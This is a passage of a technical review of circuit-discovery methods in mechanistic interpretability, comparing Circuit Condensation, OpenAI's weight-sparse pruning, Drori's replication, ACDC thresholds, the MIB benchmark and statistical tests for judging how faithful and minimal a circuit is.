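The accuracy test applies both to the masked model and to the adapted model with every connection open. Without the second check, the adapter could damage the full network in ways that the mask hides. The perplexity test compares the model with the adapter on and off, using 320 prompts.

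Senthil Kumar trains the adapter on the original model's output distribution for a similar reason. Training it on the correct answers would let it relearn the task through whatever connections were left.

To account for sampling error, the accuracy test requires the 95% lower confidence bound on 2,000 held-out prompts to meet the minimum. At an accuracy of about 95%, the measured score has to be roughly 0.8 percentage points above that minimum.

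Each failure halves the cut, from 30% to 15%, then 7.5%, then a floor of 5%. If a 5% cut fails too, the method gives the adapter up to three more attempts. When no smaller proposal passes, the search ends and returns the smallest circuit accepted so far. Starting from GPT-2 small's 2,041 connections, ten successful cuts of 30% would leave 58. (These sizes aren't comparable with Edge Pruning's, which come from a graph of about 32,500 connections.)

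### Results and the control without the adapter

Senthil Kumar tested the method on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters and four tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, completing a repeated word pair (induction), and completing a Python docstring. Each of the 32 combinations was run three times. The main comparison was with circuits that EAP-IG found in the unmodified models under the same accuracy limit. A control called C₀ used the same ranking, cuts and stopping rule as Circuit Condensation but had no adapter.

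| | EAP-IG circuit size relative to condensed | C₀ circuit size relative to condensed | Accuracy, condensed / original |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7× | 22.7× | 97.8% / 99.6% |
| Induction | 18.2× | 12.4× | 95.1% / 96.5% |
| Agreement | 5.1× | 4.5× | 77.7% / 76.4% |
| Docstring | 2.7× | 2.4× | 99.4% / 100% |
| All tasks | 8.1× | 7.4× | – |

The condensed circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's in 30 of the 32 combinations and smaller than the control's in 29. The overall ratios imply that the control's circuits were only about 9% smaller than EAP-IG's, and on IOI they were larger. Almost all of the reduction therefore comes from changing the weights. Without weight changes, the accept-or-restore procedure ensures that the circuit meets the limit on validation data but does little to shrink it.

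The method reuses the same validation prompts for a median of 32 decisions per run, which could favour circuits that suit those prompts. On a separate test set, however, 91 of the 96 final circuits met the accuracy limit, and the other five missed it by a median of 0.9 points.

The final circuits aren't always the smallest possible. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each of the 19 circuits with 13 or fewer connections. Eleven had no smaller subset that met the accuracy limit, but one circuit of 12 connections contained a subset of 3 that did. The search removes only the connections with the lowest scores, so it can miss better combinations.

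Senthil Kumar also compared the pass-or-fail test directly with an L0 penalty. The penalty runs trained gates and an adapter together for 3,000 steps, and he then looked for circuits that met both limits. In 20 of the 32 combinations, none of the tested settings produced one. Where the penalty did work, it sometimes found a much smaller circuit, with 5 connections instead of 58 for IOI on GPT-2. Most combinations were tested at only five penalty strengths, so a wider search might have succeeded more often. The results suggest that the pass-or-fail test is more reliable but doesn't always find the smallest circuit.

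### What the limits let through

An accuracy limit only weakly guarantees faithfulness. On IOI, the unmodified GPT-2's 256-connection circuit and the condensed circuit both have about 95% accuracy, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.50 from the original model and the second has 0.056. The condensed circuit's KL is lower partly because its adapter was trained to reduce it.

Five percentage points is also a lot for a task that a model almost never gets wrong. On IOI, the median error rate is 0.4% for the original models and 2.2% for the circuits, more than five times as high.

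The limit applies only to drops in accuracy, so a circuit that is *more* accurate than the model always passes. On the agreement task, the condensed circuits are slightly more accurate than the original models. But in a coarser version of the experiment, which treats each attention block as one component, the agreement circuits gave the same answer as the original model on only 74% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. Accuracy does not show these changes, as was also the case on the gender pronoun task. A limit on the share of changed answers, or on the KL, would detect them.

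The perplexity limit has a different weakness because it holds only for the text used to check it. Half of the 320 prompts resemble the IOI or docstring tasks. On WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the adapters raised perplexity by a median of 9% and at most by about 70%. Between 18 and 19 of the 32 combinations would have failed the 5% limit there.

This second limit also determines the size of some circuits. On docstring completion, accuracy stays at 100% until the perplexity test stops the search. The size of those circuits therefore depends on how much the adapter disturbs unrelated text, and is a poor measure of how many connections the task needs.

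### Which model the circuit explains

The most serious objection to Circuit Condensation is that its circuits belong to the adapted model. Senthil Kumar acknowledges this and offers several reasons to think that the circuits still describe the original:

- They choose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts.
- In the median case, all of their connections also appear in the larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model. A random set of the same size would share 8%.
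- On IOI, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which have a role in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.
- With every connection closed, accuracy falls to chance or below, so the adapter can't do the task alone.

The overlap is reassuring because it shows that training used connections that already mattered. But those connections may now do something different, since the adapter changes weights throughout the network.

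One experiment suggests that the computation did change. Senthil Kumar swapped the signal that certain heads pass on in IOI and checked whether the answer changed as the published account of the circuit predicts. The answer changed as predicted 93% of the time in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the unmodified model's circuit, and 64.5% in the full unmodified model. Part of the gap is expected, because the full model has other routes to the answer that can compensate for a swap. But the condensed circuit fits the published explanation better than GPT-2 does, so a researcher who studied only the condensed version would think GPT-2 is simpler than it is.

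The adapter also makes circuit size harder to interpret. Under the same 5-point accuracy limit, GPT-2's circuit for IOI has 256 connections with its original weights, 58 after condensation, and 5 after training gates and adapter together. Only the 256-connection circuit is part of GPT-2 as OpenAI released it.

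## Shrinking a circuit to a target task loss: OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

DiffMask and Circuit Condensation set their limits relative to the full model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, however well the full model does. They chose a fixed target so that they could compare circuit sizes across models, because they wanted to show that a transformer trained with nearly all its weights at zero has smaller and more readable circuits than a dense one.

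### The models and the tasks

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the method keeps only the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

Each of the 20 tasks has two possible answers. For example, the model must:

- close a string with a single or a double quote, to match the one that opened it;
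- close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested;
- continue a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable was created as a set or a string.

The nodes of a circuit are much smaller than attention heads. A node can be one MLP neuron, one query, key or value channel inside a head, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The residual stream is the running sum that connects the layers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A typical model in the paper has 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. It has about 180,000 nodes if its MLP layers are four times as wide as the residual stream, as in GPT-2.

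### Training the mask

Each node has a trainable number between −1 and 1, and the node is on when that number is positive. This is a straight-through mask, so the network always runs with zeros and ones. A node that is off takes its mean activation over the pretraining data. Training minimises

$$\text{task cross-entropy} + c \times k$$

where c plays the part of λ, k is the number of nodes that are on, and the cross-entropy is −ln of the probability of the correct answer, averaged over prompts. The search for good settings starts from c = 0.0001. With all 180,000 nodes on, the penalty is 18 nats. Guessing between two answers costs only 0.69, so at the start the loss is almost entirely penalty.

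The trainable numbers start close to 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Practically every node is therefore on at first, but none is far from the threshold. At the initial learning rate of 0.003, the optimiser can switch off an unneeded node in about 35 steps. (The text says the learning rate has no warm-up, while the table of initial settings includes a warm-up over 5% of training.)

Gao and colleagues also tried pruning with hard-concrete gates but could not beat this method. Keeping the nodes with the highest gradient-based scores gave much larger circuits at every target loss.

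### Bisecting for the size

The coefficient c determines the trained mask's size and loss. Training doesn't use the 0.15 target, so the loss may be above or below it. After training, the method therefore chooses the size again by bisecting for the number of nodes, k, that exactly meets the target. The paper doesn't say which nodes a given k keeps, but presumably they are the k with the highest trained mask parameters.

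Suppose that training ends with 400 nodes and a task loss of 0.11. The search might then go as follows:

| Nodes kept | Task loss | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.22 | try more |
| 300 | 0.16 | try more |
| 350 | 0.13 | try fewer |
| 325 | 0.145 | try fewer |
| 312 | 0.152 | try more |

After a few more tests it would settle at about 315 nodes. Even a search over all 180,000 possible sizes takes only about 18 tests.

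Bisection finds the smallest k only if the loss falls steadily as nodes are added. The loss can rise instead, since some nodes push the model towards the wrong answer. If the top 150 nodes in the example had a loss of 0.14, the search would miss them, because it ruled out every k below 200 after the first test.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the final k sometimes differs substantially from the number of nodes in the trained mask, but they give no figures. The mask was binary throughout training, so softness can't be the cause. More likely, the penalty and the target correspond to different points on the trade-off curve. When the gap is large, the optimiser may never have run the reported circuit, as with other kinds of rounding after training. If k has to increase, the method adds back nodes that training had removed.

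The ranking may also be poor in places because the method clamps the trained numbers to between −1 and 1. Several nodes can end up tied at a limit, and the choice of which to keep would then be arbitrary.

### Refitting the logits

Circuits pruned this way are often badly calibrated: their confidence doesn't match their accuracy. Gao and colleagues correct this by multiplying the final logits by a scale and adding a shift. They fit both values with 16 steps of LBFGS, a standard optimiser for small smooth problems. They say it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general.

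The refit can determine whether a circuit passes. Suppose the right answer's logit is always 1 higher than the wrong answer's. The loss is then 0.31, which is above the target, but doubling the logits lowers it to 0.13 without changing any answers. A circuit that always prefers the right answer by the same margin, however small, can reach any positive target if its logits are scaled up enough.

The shift can also correct wrong answers. A circuit for the quote task might give the double quote a logit 3 higher than the single quote's when double is correct, and 1 higher when it is wrong. It would then answer "double" every time and have a loss of 0.68, about the same as guessing. Subtracting 2 from the double quote's logit and doubling the result gives a loss of 0.13 and no errors. The circuit already contained the information about which quote opened the string, but it needed the refit to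 turn that information into correct answers.

The refit affects which components count as part of the circuit, as one of the paper's own examples shows. In the bracket task, the last MLP layer helps produce the right logits, and removing it hurts performance. But rescaling one of the layer's input signals makes the layer unnecessary, and Gao and colleagues describe this rescaling as equivalent to the refit.

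The order of the bisection and the refit also matters. If the refit comes only after the bisection, the finished circuit will usually have a loss below 0.15 and could have been smaller. If every test in the bisection includes a refit, the reported k depends directly on the refit. The paper describes the bisection first but doesn't rule out refitting in every test.

### 256 runs for each circuit

The method has eight settings to tune, including c, the learning rate and the mask's initial values. Gao and colleagues tune them separately for each combination of model and task with CARBS, an automatic search that uses the results so far to suggest the next settings. Each search has 32 rounds of 8 parallel runs, or 256 runs, so covering the 20 tasks for one model takes 5,120 runs.

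This removes the need to justify a particular c, since the search can change c like any other setting. The target loss of 0.15 is the stopping criterion instead. However, the search's results are generally poor in the first rounds and improve dramatically towards the end. A reported circuit size is therefore the smallest that a search of this length found, and a longer search could find a smaller circuit. A fair comparison between two models needs the same search for both, and the search should be about equally hard for each, which is difficult to check.

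### Sixteen times fewer edges

In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The target loss of 0.15 was arbitrary, but Gao and colleagues found about the same ratio when they varied it, so the result doesn't depend on that choice.

The mask penalises nodes, but the paper measures circuit size by the geometric mean number of edges across tasks. In a dense model, nearly every weight between two nodes is nonzero, so a dense circuit will have more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes. Some of the 16-fold difference would therefore remain even if both models needed equally many nodes.

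The clearest single result is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes strings. One MLP neuron in the first layer detects a quote of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which quote the model predicts. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

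The pruning algorithm tends to leave a few nodes with a negligible effect on the task loss. Gao and colleagues removed these by hand, as part of about a day's work on each of the three circuits they studied closely, and used their own judgement to decide when to stop. For the bracket task, they also removed part of an attention layer that mostly amplified another layer's signal, and rescaled that signal to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide other computations if applied carelessly.

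They also ran the test in reverse, removing only the circuit's nodes, and the task loss became much worse. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for a general audience, accordingly describes the string-closing circuit's connections as both sufficient and necessary for the task. The reverse test is valuable because a low loss alone can't show that the full model relies on the selected nodes. But the reverse test can't show what those nodes do in the full model, where a node could play a different role than it does in the circuit.

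Testing a prediction about the full model provides better evidence. The bracket circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the full model does the same, a very long list should dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this mistake in the unpruned model, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it treat a flat list as nested. Knowing only that the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15 would not have been enough to predict either mistake.

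### A different target from the full model's output

Task loss, which the original Subnetwork Probing also used, compares the masked model's output with the correct answer instead of with the full model's output. The two comparisons can conflict when the full model is wrong. Suppose the full model gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% and the right answer 10%. A circuit that gives the right answer 86% meets the 0.15 target on that prompt, but its KL divergence from the full model is 1.46 nats. A circuit that copied the full model would have a KL divergence of zero and a task loss of 2.30.

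The target also doesn't depend on the full model's loss. If the full model's loss on a task is 0.02, a circuit with a loss of 0.15 is much less accurate or confident than the full model. If the full model's loss is 0.20, the circuit has to do the task better than the model it is supposed to explain.

An average loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Like an average KL, the average loss can hide failures on a few prompts.

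The circuit may also reach the right answer by a computation the full model doesn't use. Training searches for a subset of nodes with a low loss, and a network of 20,000 nodes has about 4 × 10⁹⁶ subsets of 30. Some of these may do the task only because most of the network has been removed.

### A replication that found unfaithful circuits

Jacob Drori (2026) tested for this directly in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori trained two-layer models on simple children's stories, wrote a version of the pruning algorithm, and applied it to three tasks. The first was choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, the second was a simplified IOI task with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and the third was choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

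The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. At the same loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't come only from counting edges. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then gave the algorithm a nonsense task. The correct answer was now "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same prompt about Rita. There is no reason to expect the full model to compute this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. As Drori says, it is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger, but nobody would know in advance that 10 nodes is a plausible size for a real mechanism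 and 30 is not. A limit on the KL divergence would have rejected the nonsense circuit, because the full model doesn't give those answers.

Other failures would be harder for a KL limit to catch. In the full model, one attention head looks back strongly from the end of the prompt to the name. In a pruned pronoun circuit, the same head attends equally to every word. It still works because the circuit kept only value channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else, so averaging over the whole prompt still picks out the name. The penalty encourages this shortcut. Selective attention requires at least one query node and one key node, and the circuit saves the cost of both by doing without. (In a footnote, Gao and colleagues say that queries and keys should have shared a mask, which would at least have stopped the penalty from charging twice for each pair.)

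Some nodes even had different meanings in the circuit and in the full model. One node in an IOI circuit responded negatively to female names, but in the full model it responded positively to male names. Another node identified questions in a punctuation circuit but not in the full model.

The most informative test for the stopping criterion used the simplified IOI task. Drori pruned on prompts in which the two people have opposite genders. On these prompts, both the first name's gender and the opposite of the second name's gender give the right pronoun. The two rules give different pronouns when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first rule.

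Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15, the target Gao and colleagues use. Many of those 77 circuits had learned the second rule, so they gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

A stricter target would probably not have helped. The full model's average probability for the right answer was 89% on the opposite-gender prompts, so its loss on them was at least 0.12. The circuits already performed about as well as the full model, or better. Adding same-gender prompts would expose the wrong rule, but only because Drori knew which alternative to look for.

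Drori points out that the 100 runs aren't fully independent, because they all used settings from a single search, which may have happened to favour one rule. The models are also much smaller than OpenAI's, and most of the tests used zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The results therefore don't show that the string-closing circuit is wrong, only that reaching a task loss of 0.15 with a small, readable circuit isn't enough to establish that the circuit is right. Drori draws a similar conclusion and blames the pruning algorithm, not weight-sparse training.

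### How much the ablation changes the size

Drori switched to zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. On the pronoun task, the circuit had about 100 nodes with mean ablation and about 10 with zero ablation. This tenfold difference is not much smaller than the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models. Drori now thinks the larger circuits may have been more faithful.

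The direction of the effect isn't settled. One commenter on the post wrote that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite", with mean ablation giving smaller circuits. Both findings could be correct for different models and tasks.

Normalisation may explain part of Drori's result. Before each layer, the network rescales the residual stream to a standard size. When pruning removes most of the stream's contents, this rescaling amplifies whatever is left, so a few weak nodes can produce a confident answer. Zero ablation would tend to leave less in the stream than mean ablation does. Drori tested the general idea by fixing the scaling factors at their full-model values. This made the circuits needed to reach a given loss much larger, but didn't reliably make them more faithful. On same-gender prompts, it improved the circuits from the larger of two models and made those from the smaller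 one worse.

Like the logit refit, the amplification lets a circuit with a weak signal pass a test that depends on confidence. Fixing the normalisation while still refitting the logits would solve only part of the problem.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces each removed component with the constant that minimises the masked model's expected loss, and reports smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods gave. Zero and the mean are both constants, so for any fixed set of components, the best constants give an expected loss no higher than either. A smaller circuit is therefore evidence of a better mask only if both circuits were found with the same ablation.

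The choice of ablation also changes what the circuit has to do. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* summarises this as "The ablation determines the task." When ablated activations are replaced with their mean over IOI prompts, the circuit only has to choose which name comes next. Gao and colleagues average over all their pretraining data, so their circuits have to supply more of the context.

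### The defence of mean ablation

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They compare it with causal scrubbing, a stricter method with two conditions. Any two activations that are equivalent under an explanation must be interchangeable, and any node that is irrelevant under it must be able to take *any* value it has during pretraining without affecting the result. Their circuits meet the first condition on some tasks but not all. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

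They nevertheless argue that mean ablation is acceptable. Holding many nodes at their means can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, but this should harm performance much more often than it helps. If so, mean ablation will usually overstate circuit size, which is safer than understating it. It could also remove variation that the full model depends on, but the reverse test partly guards against that.

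This argument works well for nodes chosen without looking at the loss. It is weaker for a learned mask, because training selects the rare sets of nodes whose removal lowers the loss. Another commenter on Drori's post makes this objection, based on similar problems in work that breaks a network's weights into simple parts. In a large network, the optimiser can remove several important nodes whose effects cancel out, and reach almost any output with very few nodes left.

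The commenter suggests testing each circuit against an adversary that keeps the circuit's nodes on and chooses which of the remaining nodes to ablate to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation would fail, because the adversary could restore one half of the cancelling pair. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts. Otherwise, it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

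This could replace the ordinary 0.15 target with a stricter one that requires the task loss to stay below 0.15 under the worst ablation found. It would take more compute, since every test requires a second optimisation, and circuits would probably be larger. Drori calls for checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones under a more faithful pruning method. That seems the most important open question about the 16-fold result.

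### Other tests of weight-sparse models

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) uses a loss budget much like the OpenAI paper's. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then kept nodes from a learned ranking, subject to a limit on the loss after ablation. The limit was 0.12 in their main comparison. They also extracted two other kinds of circuit from the same models.

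Their results show that the way ties are broken can greatly change which attention heads a ranking selects. They listed the ten highest-scoring heads in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights at zero. The two lists overlapped heavily under a fixed tie-breaking rule but far less when ties were broken at random, so much of the apparent agreement had come from the rule. When bisecting for k in a ranking with many equal scores, it is therefore worth repeating the selection with the ties shuffled.

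Sparsity also doesn't ensure that a task has only one circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 small uses different connections for the same grammatical task when the wording of the prompt changes, and that the circuits for some groups of templates shared almost no connections. The researchers hoped that weight-sparse models would use a single circuit for every wording, but found no strong evidence that sparsity prevents this variation. This matters for a target loss like 0.15 because a circuit can meet it on one template and be of little use on another. Their method scores connections with gradients, so learned masks might behave somewhat differently.

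*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports a more favourable result without pruning. It uses a language model to write a short description of when a weight matters, then checks the description on new text from the full training distribution. It counts 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in sparse models as interpretable, compared with 5% to 9% in dense ones. This supports the claim that weight-sparse training makes a network easier to understand, without relying on a target loss, a choice of ablation or a refit. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no description that passed the test.

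## Choosing among finished masks: trade-off curves, statistical tests and proofs

A researcher who has trained masks at several penalty strengths, sizes or limits must still choose one of the finished circuits. The criteria for choosing don't depend on how a circuit was found, and most come from work on circuits that weren't learned as masks. They can be applied to a learned mask once it has been rounded to zeros and ones, though some provide much weaker evidence about learned masks than about other circuits.

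### ACDC's threshold

ACDC, the search that Bhaskar and colleagues compared with Edge Pruning, swaps in a corrupted value on one connection at a time. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the algorithm permanently removes the connection if this changes the output by less than a threshold τ. With M for the full model and C for the circuit that remains so far, it removes connection e if

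$$\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,C\setminus e) - \mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,C) < \tau$$

The search ends when it has tested every connection, so the threshold determines the size of the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, found KL divergence to be the simplest and most robust measure to use here. It worked fairly well on every task in the paper except docstring completion, and it doesn't require specifying right and wrong answers.

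τ has the same units as a λ that multiplies the number of connections, since both are the largest increase in KL worth accepting to remove one more. The difference is that a learned mask weighs all its connections together and can bring one back, whereas ACDC tests each connection once, in a fixed order. If two connections do the same job, the first to be tested looks useless and the second looks essential.

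τ also says little about the final KL. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC on Pythia-1.4b, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and removed 78,484 of its 80,581 connections at a τ of 0.00063. Had each removal raised the KL by the full τ, the total would have been about 50 nats. It was 0.499, so the average removal added only about 1% of what the threshold allows. (The paper's printed formula compares τ with the whole KL instead of the change. Its selected circuits have KLs at least 150 times their τ, so the experiments must have used the change.)

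### Selecting a point on the trade-off curve

Researchers can't set τ from a desired KL, so they usually try many values. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* needed one threshold for each of five Pythia models, to test whether a model uses different circuits to copy rare and common words. In the copying task, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again, and the model should then produce the target.

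The selection has three stages:

1. Run ACDC at 11 thresholds between 0.000001 and 0.01, using words sampled according to their natural frequency.
2. Keep only the circuits on the trade-off curve between KL and the share of connections kept.
3. Discard those that retain less than 80% of the full model's accuracy, have a KL of 0.5 or more, or fall outside an expected size range for that model. A human reviewer then chooses from what is left.

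| Model | Connections in the model | τ | Connections kept | KL (nats) | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 436 (32.9%) | 0.238 | 85.0% |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 1,396 (12.2%) | 0.284 | 96.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 3,444 (4.3%) | 0.285 | 96.8% |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 939 (9.4%) | 0.485 | 94.1% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2,097 (2.6%) | 0.499 | 94.1% |

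The KL limit of 0.5 probably determined the choice of threshold τ for Pythia-1.4b, whose circuit only just passes. The next higher threshold gave 1,197 connections and presumably exceeded the limit. When the study extracted its final circuits for this model on new data at the same τ, their KLs were between 0.51 and 0.65, all above the limit used to choose τ.

For Pythia-410m, the limit was much looser. The next threshold up gave 2,073 connections, and that circuit may also have had a KL below 0.5. If it did, either the expected size range or the reviewer's judgement ruled it out. The paper doesn't give the ranges or their source.

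An expected size range is a prior belief about the answer. It can be reasonable, since a circuit containing 60% of the model is useless as an explanation however low its KL divergence. But if a researcher expects a circuit to contain 2% to 5% of the connections and discards every mask outside that range, a result of 4.3% is no evidence that the behaviour is concentrated in a small part of the model. Researchers should at least publish the range with the result, so that readers can tell how much it determined the reported size.

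These problems barely weaken the paper's own conclusion. Each model had one threshold for all word frequencies, so separate tuning can't explain the differences between its circuits. Moving one threshold up or down changed the circuits' performance on words of other frequencies by at most 5.5 percentage points. Circuit size was much less stable. For Pythia-1.4b, the three neighbouring thresholds gave 1,197, 2,097 and 3,770 connections. The sweeps took about 289 of the project's 736 GPU-hours.

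The filters also depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps only the selected connections when it evaluates a circuit. The common alternative is to keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so an 80% limit can be much easier to meet under the alternative. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* also found that small, reasonable-seeming changes in method often change the scores significantly.

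A more automatic choice would be the point where the trade-off curve bends, but where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the axes. In the invented run described earlier, the KL starts to rise steeply below about 150 components when size is plotted on a linear axis, but the same six points have no clear bend there on a logarithmic axis.

The whole procedure would work for learned masks, with values of λ or target sizes in place of τ. Zhang and colleagues used a similar procedure, training at 22 targets and keeping the smallest circuit above 85%. Theirs is easier to repeat because it leaves out the size range and the reviewer.

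### Scoring every size at once

Someone who wants to compare methods can avoid choosing a size altogether. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the difference in logits between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the corrupted one, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than an empty one, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The benchmark calculates f for circuits containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections, and combines the values into two scores:

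$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

Here k is the share of connections kept, and the integrals are approximated by joining the measured points with straight lines. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better, so leaving out components that hurt performance raises it. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0 and penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. A target task loss and a KL limit differ in the same way.

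The benchmark includes one learned mask, trained with uniform gradient sampling, a technique from *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. On IOI, it has a CMD of 0.03 for both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, close to the best scores of 0.02 and 0.01, while random circuits score above 0.7. On multiple-choice questions it scores worse, at 0.20 against 0.05 for the best method, and it needed too much memory for the larger models. The methods rank all connections and then cut the ranking at each size, so a mask trained at one penalty strength is apparently evaluated mostly at sizes it wasn't trained for.

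The scores also give small circuits very little weight. Sizes up to 5% cover only a twentieth of the range of the integral, although most of the circuits discussed so far are in it. Two invented methods show the effect:

| | f at 0.1% to 5% | f at 10%, 20% and 50% | f at 100% | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.074 |
| Method B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.075 |

Method B recovers 90% of the behaviour with a thousandth of the model, while method A recovers nothing until it has more than a twentieth. Most researchers looking for a circuit would much prefer B, but A scores marginally higher when recovery is integrated over the fraction of the model kept. Integrating over the logarithm of that fraction would rank B higher.

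Mueller and colleagues describe their measure as useful mainly for relative comparisons, and it works for that purpose. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a community competition that used the same scoring, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well. But CMD scores a method rather than a single circuit, so someone who adopts the winning method still has ten circuits and no rule for choosing which to publish.

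The benchmark avoids the problem in one case, a small model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. For this model, it measures how often a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. The learned mask scores 0.74, the best method 0.81, and a random ranking 0.44.

### Testing a circuit against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replace fixed cut-offs with statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be unlikely were it true. None of the six circuits they tested is a learned mask. Two come from programs compiled with Tracr and four from trained models. They call those four manually discovered, although one of them, the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, came from the ACDC paper.

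Three of the tests check whether a circuit has an ideal property.

**Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about half the time. If Δ is the circuit's score on a prompt minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|\,P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\,\right| < \epsilon$$

with ε set to 0.1. The test counts the prompts on which the circuit does better and calculates how unlikely that count would be. It ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit whose score is always lower by a tiny amount fails, while one that is wildly too high on half the prompts and wildly too low on the other half passes.

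The **independence** test assumes that removing the circuit should leave the rest of the model with no information about the task, so its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. The test measures the dependence between the two lists of scores, then shuffles one list many times and counts how often the dependence is greater after shuffling than before.

**Minimality.** This test checks whether every connection in the circuit matters. It measures the average change in the circuit's score when each connection is removed. To estimate the effect of removing an unnecessary connection, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new connections, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that the real connection has a larger effect than these random ones more than 90% of the time. Rejecting it means the connection is unnecessary.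 The test divides the significance level of 0.05 by the number of connections in the circuit, because testing many connections would otherwise produce false alarms.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | outputs identical | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
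| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | disputed |

The paper contradicts itself on the docstring circuit. Its main text and results table describe the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half its connections differ significantly from random ones. The induction circuit may have succeeded partly because ACDC had already removed the connections with small effects.

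The failures on minimality were substantial, as Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

Two further tests compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test uses 100 random circuits to test whether the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. To pass at the 0.05 level, the candidate must beat 96 of the 100. The IOI and greater-than circuits pass even when the random circuits contain 90% of the model. The docstring and induction circuits pass against random circuits containing 30% of the model.

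The last test, partial necessity, compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random connections. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random connections came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. On IOI and greater-than, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit when activations from corrupted prompts replaced the removed ones. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that removal tests alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

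### A test as a stopping rule

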